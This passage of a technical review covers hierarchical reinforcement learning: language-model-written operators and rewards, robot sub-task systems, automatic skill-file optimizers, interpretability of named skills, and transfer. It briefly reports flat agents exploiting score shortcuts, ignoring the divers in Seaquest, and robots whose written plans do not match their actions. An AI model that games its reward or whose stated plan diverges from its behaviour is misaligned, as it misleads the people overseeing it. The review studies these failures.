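It is easy to check whether a reward machine's extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that they do if no loop through the machine earns a positive total and the final reward outweighs everything else the agent can collect. In the corrected key task, picking up the key earns 0.1 and dropping it costs 0.1, so the agent can't gain by repeating the two. They cancel exactly only without discounting, which makes the later penalty count for slightly less. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for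 Neural Decision Making*, also use rewards that a language model can write, and in some versions add written rules for choosing among the skills.

### Writing operators and correcting them

A language model that writes the whole design before training can get details wrong, and the systems above cannot automatically detect these errors once training begins. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested on the game Craftax and a simpler version of it, uses the agent's experience to correct the design. The language model reads a guide to the game and writes operators, along with code that detects each skill's success and computes its reward. For example, the operator for making an iron pickaxe requires a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, iron and coal. Its effects are that the agent gains the iron pickaxe and uses up some of the materials.

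1. A program discards any operator whose preconditions no sequence of other operators can reach, and any that duplicates another's effects. For the goal of collecting a diamond, the model proposed 12 operators and 8 survived.
2. A planner finds a sequence of operators that leads to the goal, and the agent next trains the earliest skill in it that it has not yet learned.
3. In each episode, the agent runs the skills it already has until the new skill's preconditions hold, then practises the new skill. It moves on when that skill succeeds 30% of the time.
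4. After the first successes, the language model compares the operator with a record of what happened and corrects it. If the operator changes, training for that skill starts again.

The language model had estimated that the agent would need 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before it could mine a diamond, but the agent needed only 9, 5 and 1. The record has to cover the whole attempt. For example, if a pickaxe takes three iron but the operator requires two, the agent occasionally succeeds because it finds a third piece nearby, and a record of only the start and end would suggest that two were enough.

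Zabounidis and colleagues also address a weakness of recursively optimal hierarchies. In Dietterich's two-room maze, Exit chose the nearer door because its reward did not depend on what came next. SCALAR trains earlier skills partly on the rewards of later ones, so the skill for collecting iron learns not to leave the agent low on health beside a monster, even though that would meet its operator's definition of success.

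Every agent trained for a billion frames, and the table shows success rates averaged over five runs. The flat agents include versions with memory and with an exploration bonus, and the table gives the best of them for each task.

| Task | Best flat agent | SCALAR | SCALAR without corrections or saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Eat a plant the agent has grown | 55.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
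| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 22.9% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent must sleep, eat and drink in the meantime. The guide does not mention this, and the language model added it only after seeing successful attempts.

With saved states, the simulator stores the moment when a new skill's preconditions first hold and often restarts the agent from there, which a real robot can't do. Without them, the success rate for the Gnomish Mines fell to 1.3%, because the agent spent nearly all its time repeating skills it had already learned. A version with a memory network reached 8.2% without saved states, so the method does not always depend on them.

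The flat agents received a reward for every achievement in the game, while SCALAR practised only what its plan required. Some of SCALAR's advantage on diamonds therefore comes from concentrating on the goal. The same focus hurt it in the dungeon, where the flat agents could use fighting skills they had already learned.

People still supply the facts that operators can refer to, such as what the agent carries and how far it is from a table. The language model cannot write a precondition that depends on anything else.

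### Robots that take instructions in words

In recent robot systems, a model that takes in images and text writes each sub-task as a short sentence, and another model, or another part of the same one, turns the sentence into movement. These systems mostly learn by imitating recordings instead of from rewards, so where the sentences come from matters as much as how the system is trained.

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained the two levels separately, starting from the same vision-language model. The upper model takes the user's request and camera images and produces a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower model takes the command and the images and produces arm movements. The upper model chooses a command again every second, or as soon as the user speaks.

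The commands came from recordings of people steering the robots by remote control. The researchers cut these into pieces of one to three seconds and labelled each with what the robot was doing. They then used another vision-language model to generate a request that could have prompted the action in each piece. For a robot picking up a chocolate bar, the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?" When trained without these requests, the upper model ignored clarifications such as "this is not trash".

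Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method and a judge who did not know which method was running. The system's commands matched what the user wanted over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general model, in the same role. GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the robot's data, sometimes issued commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert gave the commands, the lower-level model made almost no mistakes carrying them out, so most failures came from the choice of sub-task.

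A flat policy trained on the same data, including the invented requests, did worse and often cleared the whole table when the user had asked for only some of the items. This is fairly direct evidence that the separate step of choosing a command helped. One weakness is that the upper model has no estimate of how often the lower one succeeds at a given command, which SayCan's value functions provided.

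Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, put both levels into one network and train them together. With *o* for the camera images and joint positions, ℓ for the user's request, ℓ̂ for the sub-task and *a* for the next short stretch of movement, the model is

$$\pi(a,\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)=\pi(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)\;\pi(a\mid o,\hat\ell)$$

The robot's movement depends on the sub-task and only indirectly on the user's request. If a user asks the robot to put the dishes away and be gentle with the blue bowl, but the sub-task is only "pick up the bowl", the warning does not affect how the robot moves.

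People wrote descriptions of the sub-tasks in every recording of a multi-stage task. In a later stage of training, experts guided a robot through household jobs one spoken or written command at a time, while the learned lower level controlled its movements. The researchers recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots working in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms and captioned images from the web.

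The robots put away dishes and laundry in three homes that were not in the training data. In mock homes, a model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. The new model clearly beat its predecessor, π0, but it was trained on more varied data as well as sub-task labels, so that comparison is weak evidence of how much the labels contributed.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator model issues instructions and an action model converts them into movement. The action model can also write out reasoning steps before it moves, breaking the instructions down further.

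### Skills that are only text

For agents that run on a language model, such as those that repair software, the word "skill" often means a file of written instructions that the model reads at the start of every task, rather than a trained controller. The model does not change. Several programs now try to improve these files automatically. An editor model reads logs of the agent's attempts and adds rules to the file. The program keeps the new version if the agent solves more tasks on a small trial set.

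In October 2026, Zhou, Peng and colleagues tested three skill optimizers in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, using two language models and three sets of tasks covering work at a computer terminal, customer service and office procedures. All runs began with the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before declaring a task finished. Of the 18 combinations of optimizer, model and task set, two returned that skill unchanged. Each of the 16 learned skills was then run three times on 18, 75 or 120 new tasks, depending on the set.

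On average, success was 0.1 percentage points higher with the learned skills than with the original hand-written skill, and agents using the learned skills read about 16% more text. In five of the six pairings of model and task set, agents with no skill did worse than agents with the hand-written skill, by 2.7 to 9.7 points.

The programs had nevertheless reported gains, some of them large. The trial sets had at most 30 tasks, so one extra success added at least 3.3 percentage points. Keeping the best of several noisy scores also makes a gain likely even when the skill has not improved. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by replaying each program's selection rule on copies of the original skill. A rule that accepts any version with a higher score in one trial accepted an identical copy 24% to 41% of the time. Requiring a higher score in two trials cut this to between 6% and 17%.

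The extra reading came mainly from extra steps, since each step sends the whole conversation to the model again. Of 59 edits made for one of the models, 58 lengthened the file. About half of the added rules were instructions for the agent to check something again, and none were instructions to read less.

On office procedures with the model GPT-6-Luna, however, all three learned skills beat the original, by 4.2 to 6.4 points. In the same setting, two of the programs also started from a three-word skill and raised success by 18.3 and 19.4 points, to about the level they reached from the hand-written skill. Automatic editing could thus replace a person's instructions in that case, but it rarely improved on good ones.

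Zabounidis and colleagues also let a language model revise its own text, with much better results. A likely reason is that the feedback was more specific. If a record shows that the agent used one piece of iron, the model can see which number to change. An editor who sees only that a score rose from 17 to 18 tasks out of 30 can't tell which of several new rules helped, if any did.

### How much of the design has moved

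The four parts of a hierarchy from the opening section show which decisions the models have taken over:

| System | List of sub-tasks | Condition that ends each | Policy inside each | Choice among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, from Ahn and colleagues | People | Learned | Learned | Language model's score times estimated success |
| MaestroMotif, from Klissarov and colleagues | People | Model's code, from a person's description | Learned from a reward based on a model's judgements | Model's code |
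| ARM-FM, from Creus Castanver and colleagues | Model, with some human corrections | Model's code | Learned from rewards the model wrote | Follows the model's automaton |
| SCALAR, from Zabounidis and colleagues | Model, with corrections during training | Model's code | Learned from rewards the model wrote | Planner |
| Hi Robot, from Shi and colleagues | People, through labels on recordings | One-second timer, or the user speaks | Learned by imitation | Learned by imitation |
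| π0.5, from Black and colleagues | People, through labels on recordings | Model predicts a new sub-task | Learned by imitation | Learned by imitation |

In most rows, a programmer no longer writes the sub-tasks as code, but the systems still need human work. For the robots, people label recordings on a large scale. For the games, people choose the skills, supply the facts that code can refer to, and check the results. The robot systems have no fixed list of sub-tasks because the upper model can produce any sentence, but it learns which sentences to produce from the divisions that people marked in the recordings.

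The language model also completes most of these designs before the agent learns to carry them out. A fixed hierarchy written by a model can exclude the best policy just as a programmer's can, and a model's errors may be harder to foresee. Much of the evidence comes from games that people have written a lot about, such as NetHack and imitations of Minecraft, so a model's first draft is likely to be better there than in an unfamiliar setting.

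Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game's recipes to test how SCALAR performs when the language model's draft operators are wrong. When a crafting table required three pieces of wood instead of two, SCALAR collected a diamond 0.7% of the time with the original operators and 86.7% of the time when the language model could correct them. A flat agent, which had no written recipe to follow, succeeded 32.8% of the time.

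## What an observer can read from a hierarchical policy

The sub-tasks that people and language models write usually have names, and these names are the main reason to expect a hierarchical agent to be easier to follow than a flat one. "Navigate(R)" is more informative to someone watching a taxi than "North". But an observer may want to know four different things, and the name settles only the first. In Dietterich's taxi task, an observer can find out all four. Suppose the taxi is one square from R, where a passenger is waiting, and it moves north:

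- Which sub-task is active? Navigate(R). Root called Get, and Get called Navigate(R).
- Why did the agent choose it? Root had no alternative, because Put cannot run until the passenger is aboard. Get compared Navigate(R), worth −2, with an illegal Pickup, worth about −12.
- What does its training reward? Reaching R in as few moves as possible.
- How does the agent carry it out? It looks up the values of the four moves on the taxi's square and takes the best.

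In most hierarchical agents, an observer can answer only some of these questions without further experiments:

| System | Active sub-task | Reason for the choice | What training rewards | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXQ | Name | Stored value of each child | Written ending and pseudo-reward | Stored value of each move |
| SDRL | Name | Written rules and learned values | Written effects | Neural network |
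| Hi Robot | Sentence | Neural network | Similarity to labelled recordings | Neural network |
| HIRO | Target position | Neural network | Closeness to the target | Neural network |
| Option-critic | Number | Learned values | The task's reward | Learned policy |
| Wayfarer | Number | Neural network | Change in a learned feature | Neural network |

Klissarov and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, argue that people will need to interpret the decisions of powerful agents to keep them aligned with human aims. An observer who can follow an agent at the level of named skills can also correct it at that level. But Klissarov and colleagues add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour, and that abstraction in a program can hide important details.

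Saulières (2026) points out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers did not develop hierarchical reinforcement learning to explain policies. The survey covers more than 250 papers and lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, of which 12 focus on interpretability. Four of the 12 label or describe policies in words, and in three a planner produces the upper level.

Sub-task names can mislead an observer because the designer usually chooses them before training. A name describes the behavior the designer intended, which may differ from what the agent learns. For example, Dietterich's looping robot walked back out of the room while carrying out a sub-task for reaching the goal.

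### NEXUS: written rules above neural skills

Emunds and colleagues designed a system called NEXUS to make the first three questions answerable. At every time step, the agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. An upper level picks a skill, and that skill's neural network picks the primitive action. Each skill has its own written reward, and all skills learn from all the experience, whichever one was active. They compared three kinds of upper level:

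- The neural version learns how much game reward to expect after choosing each skill, and picks the highest.
- The symbolic version follows written rules, exactly one of which applies in any state.
- The neuro-symbolic version uses written rules to decide which skills are permitted, and a neural network to choose among them.

They tested these on two Atari games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with six random seeds for each result. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface for oxygen. The symbolic version has four rules:

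1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

An observer can trace every choice of skill to one of these lines and change the line if the choice was bad. To measure how easy the rules are to follow, Emunds and colleagues counted the conditions a reader must check for each decision. The average is 3 for the symbolic version, 2.5 for the neuro-symbolic version, and 23.56 for NUDGE, an earlier system whose 16 written rules choose primitive actions directly. These averages weight every route through the rules equally, regardless of how often each comes up in play.

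The gap also depends on what the rules have to cover. Two of NUDGE's rules send the submarine up when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, and the first rule of NEXUS does the same. The other 14 handle aiming, firing, dodging and steering towards divers. For example, one fires left when a visible enemy is to the left at the same depth and the submarine is facing it. NEXUS leaves these tasks to neural networks, which the count excludes, so the observer has less to read partly because less of the policy can be read.

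Emunds and colleagues also checked whether the agents pursued the goals in the games' manuals. Flat agents often find a shortcut to a high score, such as shooting enemies in Seaquest and ignoring the divers. The table shows the average number of divers collected in Seaquest, and how much of the level the agent completed in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her baby. It also shows the results when the researchers removed all threats from the games after training. PPO and PQN are flat neural agents, and BlendRL combines written logic with a neural policy.

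| Agent | Seaquest, divers | Seaquest without threats, divers | Kangaroo, level completed | Kangaroo without threats, level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

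All three versions of NEXUS did better on these goals than the flat neural agents. Without enemies in Seaquest, the scores of PPO, PQN and the neural version of NEXUS fell to zero, while the symbolic version's score rose from about 2,200 to 9,400, with a large spread between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which stop the agent from choosing skills it no longer needs. When they removed the need to drink in Crafter, every version of NEXUS did as well as before or better.

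Written rules did not always help, since the symbolic version made much less progress in the simplified Kangaroo. BlendRL also beat every version of NEXUS on all four measures. Emunds and colleagues attribute the results of NUDGE and BlendRL on the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic, which takes more work to produce. The results show that an agent with a readable upper level need not perform worse than flat neural agents, but not that NEXUS is the best way to use written rules.

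The neuro-symbolic version is also less readable than its short rules make it seem. In Seaquest, the rules always permit fighting. The agent spent about 20% of its steps collecting divers, which was about 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so they must have allowed it about two thirds of the time. In those steps, the rules permitted at least two skills, and a neural network made the final choice. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network with a random choice among the permitted skills, performance dropped noticeably, so the network's unreadable choices matter.

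Making the system readable took a good deal of human work. GPT-4o drafted the skills, rules and most of the rewards, then Emunds and colleagues changed thresholds, priorities and reward terms. They wrote the Crafter rewards by hand. The agents also received object lists directly from the game, which a system working from camera images could not do. In one test, the object list missed 10% of detections and gave slightly wrong positions. When this noise appeared only after training, every agent did much worse in Seaquest, though not in Kangaroo. If a rule relied on a list with a missed detection, the observer would still see a clear reason for the choice, but that reason would be false.

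### When the name and the behaviour differ

Some skills in NEXUS have names that don't fully match their rewards. GPT-4o's draft rewarded the fighting skill when the number of enemies fell. In the final version, the reward is +1 when the score rises and −1 when the player loses a life, so anything that raises the score counts as success at "fighting". The surfacing skill is rewarded when the oxygen refills, although the rules also call it to deliver the divers. This mismatch does little harm because both happen at the surface. Still, an observer who wants to know what a skill is for has to read its reward as well as its name.

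A learned reward can also mislead an observer. Lintunen and Machado saw their agent track cars in Freeway. If an option's reward depended on those cars, an observer who saw only that reward rising might wrongly conclude that the option worked.

In goal-conditioned hierarchies, the high-level policy can set a goal that the low-level policy never reaches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists impossible sub-goals as a practical difficulty with these hierarchies. HIRO's relabelled goals more accurately describe what the robot did, but they are not the goals the high-level policy set.

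*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) argues that relabelling without enforcing completion leads the high-level policy to keep choosing ineffective sub-goals. Its method gives the high-level policy a positive return only when the low-level policy reaches the assigned sub-goal, which makes sub-goals a more reliable guide to where the agent will go. In simple settings, however, the trained high-level policy often reached the final goal in a single step. The sub-goal was then just the final goal, so an observer could not use it to predict the agent's route.

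### Robots that do something other than the sentence

Sentences should be the easiest labels to read, and researchers have measured how often robots act on them. Most of these measurements are of vision-language-action models, which turn images and words into robot movements. These models can carry out a user's request directly or serve as the lower level of a hierarchy.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a model that writes its next sub-task and then acts. On familiar tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the written plan was right every time, and most failures came from movements that did not carry it out. For example, the robot might grasp the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup. In an example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), which has a separate planner,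 the controller grasped some other object every time the planner issued "grasp the screw". The planner could tell it to drop the object but could not get it to pick up the right one. In both cases, the text correctly describes what the robot should do, so an observer who read only the text would miss the failure.

The mismatch is much larger when the instruction conflicts with what the robot usually does in a scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. They tested four models in simulation and two of them on real robots. They counted a trial as directed at an object if the robot made a committed approach or tried to handle it:

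| Model and setting | Went for the object it was told to take | Went for the old object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots did respond to language. On one group of LIBERO tasks, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut success from 97–98% to 4–12%. Jiang and colleagues could also recover the newly named object from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers, yet the robots still went for the old object. Reading a model's internal state may therefore mislead an observer in the same way as reading the instruction.

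Many robot datasets may pair each scene with one object or task, so a policy can predict the right movement from the scene alone. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a meaningless instruction such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real one, and a robot reached for an object that was no longer there. These results do not show that every hierarchy with worded commands fails this way. Hi Robot's lower level carried out a human expert's commands almost without mistakes, perhaps because its short, separately labelled recordings gave it more practice at following different commands.

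Even when a robot does the right sub-task, its instructions may have little effect on how it does it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. It finds that both general models and models designed to follow instructions better consistently have trouble following the second kind. It suggests this is because the instruction in a training recording usually describes only the task and stays the same while the actions change.

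### Testing whether a plan affects the actions

An observer can check a plan by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, did this with a robot system in which a planner writes waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm's joints, an open or closed gripper, and the time allowed for the movement. A second network, the executor, turns the waypoint into movement, but it also sees the images and the user's instruction. Xie and colleagues measured the waypoint's influence as

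$$S=\frac{\text{typical change in the actions when the waypoint changes}}{\text{typical change in the actions when only the random noise changes}}$$

The executor generates movements from random noise, so its actions vary a little even with the same input. With an ordinary design, erasing the target position changed the actions only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Erasing it while the robot was working had little effect on success. The executor did respond to the time allowed, so the plan had some influence, but the target position, which an observer would naturally display on a screen, had almost none.

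Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the executor and trained it in a way that discouraged shortcuts. On LIBERO's long tasks, success rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the target now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. They built the original system for these experiments, so the 0.6% figure does not apply to robot hierarchies in general. They also warn that *S* can be very large in a model that fails its tasks, so they combine it with success rates.

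A plan in words can also be consistent with the actions without causing them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that generate a description of the scene, a reason, a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping", and then a route. An annotator compared one model's text on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning had improved its routes. The routes often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

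Foutter and colleagues show that if the text determines the route, the steps must be consistent with each other. Consistent steps don't prove that the text determines the route, because the network could compute the route directly from the images and also produce a plausible explanation. A stronger test would overwrite "lane keeping" with "turn right" and check that the car turns right. Foutter and colleagues considered this test impractical to train on directly, so they trained a second model to judge consistency and rewarded the driving model for consistency. On artificial images of rare situations, the resulting model responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model.

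Wu and colleagues instead corrected the behaviour while the robot was working. Their system generates ten possible action sequences for each written sub-task, predicts the result of each in a simulator, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the final predicted image matches the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On familiar tasks, 94% to 97% of attempts succeeded. With a new camera angle and background, only 45% did, but this was still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. Checking the actions makes the written plan a better guide to the robot's behaviour, but the method needs a way to predict outcomes, and the vision-language model can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object.

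### When better control is harder to follow

Some agents with accurately labeled sub-tasks perform better when they can abandon a sub-task before finishing it. In the Fickle Taxi task, greedy execution, in which the agent chooses again at every step, let the agent drop an outdated Navigate sub-task and reach the optimal policy. An observer can still see which sub-task is best at each moment, but can no longer assume that the agent will finish it. NEXUS also chooses a skill at every step, but in its symbolic version an observer can trace every switch to a written rule.

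Wayfarer shifts from options to primitive actions as rooms become familiar, so an observer who follows only the options can see how the agent explores but misses its most practised behaviour. Lintunen and Machado measured this shift in Montezuma's Revenge against a random choice among the ten options and 18 primitive actions, which would pick an option about 36% of the time. Wayfarer's exploration noise also often switched a choice between an option and a primitive action, so a single choice during training is weak evidence of what the agent had learned to prefer.

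In arguing for interpretability, Klissarov and colleagues assume that the agent acts through its skills. Requiring the agent to finish every sub-task so that people can follow its behavior may reduce its reward. The size of the loss depends on the task. In the landmark grid, it was about one move per trip.

### Inspecting an option that has no name

Learned options are usually numbered, not named, and the simplest way to find out what one does is to run it alone. *SkillTree* (2024) trains an agent for a simulated kitchen and puts a small decision tree above its learned skills. The tree is only three levels deep, yet the agent completes 3.03 of four kitchen sub-tasks on average. *SkillTree* identified what each skill does by making the agent use only that skill and recording which sub-tasks it completed. Lintunen and Machado inspected Wayfarer's options in much the same way.

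An option run alone may behave differently than it does in ordinary play. In ordinary play, a Wayfarer option has only about a 1% chance of running for 20 steps without ending, so one that reaches a distant key when run alone may only move the player a short way along a ladder there. The test result can also depend on the starting point.

A second approach is to examine what affects an option's reward. Lintunen and Machado calculated which parts of the screen most affected the features that define Wayfarer's options. In three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, these included keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the on-screen display. An observer can learn from this what the rewards are sensitive to, but not whether any option learned to use it.

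*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write the missing name. The system runs the option's policy and adds the option to a library under that name only if the policy's success rate exceeds a threshold. A reliable option with a slightly wrong name could still pass, since the success rate measures the policy, not the name. The mistake could spread, because the system later looks up stored options by name when it needs a similar one.

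A discovered hierarchy may also be too large to read. HiSD's 36 trees for the fixed-order pickaxe recordings averaged about 13 nodes, compared with nine for the single tree from the programmed labels. Harvey and colleagues report that OMPN, one of the earlier methods, produced a different tree for each of the 500 recordings. The number of trees roughly indicates how much an observer would have to read, but not whether they would understand the agent afterwards.

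### Whether people understand the agent better

No published user study seems to test whether people understand a hierarchical agent better than a flat one. Emunds and colleagues leave such a study to future work and instead count rules and checks. They argue that a few conditions fit easily within human working memory. This is reasonable, but it applies to the rules and not the whole agent.

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) studies agents that cooperate with human teammates through a shared hierarchy of sub-tasks. It suggests that communicating about sub-tasks is much easier than communicating about single actions, but leaves communication between people and agents to future research. It also notes that designing the hierarchy and adapting the environment for training take extra engineering work.

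A useful study would show people the same agent with and without its sub-task names and ask them to predict its next move or notice when it is about to fail. It should include cases where the names are wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials, a person who trusted the instruction would have predicted the wrong object at least 86% of the time.

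## How designed and learned sub-tasks carry over to new tasks

One of the main reasons to build a hierarchy is to reuse its parts on new tasks. Experiments on a single task, such as those in which Nachum and colleagues traced most of hierarchy's advantage to exploration, don't test this. How much of a hierarchy can be reused depends on what has changed between tasks.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an agent has learned Dietterich's taxi task, and someone then gives it a different job.

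A new task may need the same sub-tasks in a different order, such as a patrol that visits all four marked squares. Navigate's routes are still correct, so the agent can keep all 400 of Navigate's values. But the old Root can call only Get and Put, so a person has to write a new Root that can call Navigate directly.

If the taxi moves to a city with different streets, Get, Put and Navigate are still a sensible way to divide the work. But Navigate's table holds values for the old city's squares, so the agent has to learn the routes again. A designer who had written the routes by hand would have to rewrite them.

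A new task may keep the same streets but change the effects of actions, for example because ice makes the taxi skid. Hand-written routes do not change, even if another street is now quicker. A MAXQ sub-task specifies where the drive ends but not the route, so the agent can learn a new one. Likewise, it can learn to open the sticking door that Klissarov and colleagues describe, provided the designer's list of permitted actions includes the jiggle the door needs. With new dynamics, a state abstraction may also leave out information the agent needs. If the passenger's luggage slowed the taxi on hills, the best route would depend on whether the passenger was aboard, but Navigate ignores this.

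Finally, a new task may need a sub-task that the hierarchy lacks. If the taxi gains a fuel tank and the designer does not add a Refuel sub-task, no policy in the hierarchy fills the tank, however long the agent trains. A flat agent that has the Fillup action can learn to use it.

Most of the evidence concerns new orders and layouts. The sticking door is only an illustration. Zabounidis and colleagues tested changed rules by altering a crafting recipe, and their agent almost always failed until a language model corrected its operators. When Emunds and colleagues removed the threats from two games, NEXUS's written rules helped in one and did poorly in the other.

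### Putting known sub-tasks in a new order

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, asked how little a person needs to specify for an agent to learn reusable sub-tasks. For each task, the person writes a sketch, an ordered list of sub-task names. In a crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The person doesn't define when "get wood" is over or reward the agent for doing it, and the sketches show only that the two tasks share this step.

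Each name *b* has its own small neural network, π_b, which chooses among the primitive actions and an extra action, STOP. The agent runs the networks in the order of the sketch and moves to the next one whenever the current one chooses STOP. In the crafting game, the reward comes only when the whole task is complete. The update for the network's parameters, θ_b, follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_b}J=\sum_{\tau}\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_b}\log\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)\,\bigl(q_i-c_\tau(s_i)\bigr)$$

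The sums run over the tasks τ whose sketches contain *b*, and over the steps *i* at which *b* was in control. Here, q_i is the discounted reward that followed step *i*, and c_τ(s_i) is the reward the agent had learned to expect there in task τ. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Each task needs its own estimate of expected reward because the same pile of wood is worth different amounts in different tasks. Every task that uses "get wood" updates it, which pushes it towards behaviour that works in all of them.

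Training starts with short sketches. When the average reward on every task in the current set reaches 0.8 out of 1, the agent moves on to sketches one step longer. Without this gradual increase, an agent that acts at random almost never completes a task of four or five steps, so it has nothing to learn from.

Andreas and colleagues held back two four-step crafting tasks and trained on the others. They then tested the agent on the held-back tasks in two ways. In one test, it received a sketch and had to succeed without further training. In the other, it had no sketch and used reinforcement learning to find a good order for its existing sub-tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

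| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for each named sub-task | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network for all tasks, with the sketch as input | 49% | 1% | – |
| A separate network for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic | 47% | – | 42% |

The agent in the second row is the most informative comparison. It saw the same sketches but could not use a new one, so having separate parts mattered as well as having the information. Option-critic learned its options without sketches, and they also kept most of their usefulness on the new tasks. The main advantage of sketches over option-critic was therefore that the agent learned the original tasks better. The test was small, with two held-back tasks from the same game, and both needed only sub-tasks the agent already had.

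Andreas and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow winding paths. After learning short paths, it quickly learned longer ones, including some whose sketches contained names that had not appeared in the sketches for short paths. So a person who notices that a task needs a new sub-task can add it by writing a new name, and the agent learns it alongside those it already has, but the agent still depends on a person to notice.

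### Giving a skill the same view of every place

Reordering sub-tasks is easy when the agent stays in one environment because the states keep their meaning, but in a new building they don't. In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) consider a robot that searches two buildings for the same kind of object, using a separate map for each. Place 12 on one map is unrelated to place 12 on the other, so what the robot learned about one doesn't apply to the other. But if the object gives off heat, a temperature gauge means the same thing in both buildings. Konidaris et al. call tasks related if the agent has at least one such shared feature in all of them, and they call the space of shared features agent space. They argue that transfer is impossible without any shared features.

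The idea goes back to Konidaris and Barto's *Building Portable Options* (2006). They tested it in "lightworlds", which are rows of rooms with locked doors. To leave a room, the robot must press a lock, and it must be holding the key if the room contains one. The ordinary state lists the room number, the robot's position in the room, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The robot also has 12 light sensors, three on each side, which give higher readings the closer it is to open doors, keys and locks. Konidaris and Barto supplied three options, for picking up a key, unlocking a door and going through a door. The options' policies depended only on the sensors, while the high-level policy used the ordinary state.

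Konidaris and Barto tested these options in a lightworld where they had not been trained. In its first lightworld, an agent with these options learned no faster than one with no options. After practice in one other lightworld, it learned much faster than an agent that had to learn its options from scratch using the ordinary state. After practice in up to ten, it performed nearly as well as an agent given perfect options for the test world.

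An agent with both kinds of option did better still. One reason is that the 12 sensor readings describe a larger space than any single lightworld, so the portable options are harder to learn from scratch. Another is that an option learned from the ordinary state can find the shortest route to a particular key, whereas a portable option has to work for all keys and is slightly less efficient at each.

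The weak point is the choice of sensors that define the agent space, which Konidaris and Barto call "a difficult design problem", though they expected researchers to get better at it with practice. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to build an agent space. The manuscript appeared in April 2026, but the research dates from 2018 to 2021.

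Their method describes a state by the outcomes that would follow each sequence of *k* actions. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, which in a lightworld are changes to the room, the keys, the doors and the goal. With *k* = 2, for example, one entry in the description records whether the agent would gain a key by moving east and then using the pickup action. Two squares in different lightworlds look the same to an option if all their entries match.

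Vereecken and colleagues generated all 660 tasks of a certain kind on a six-cell grid, with 2,544 states in total. When they described the states by outcomes over six actions, only 370 were distinct. With three actions the number fell to 217, so a skill learned in one state would apply in more places, but the description no longer contained everything the agent needed to act optimally.

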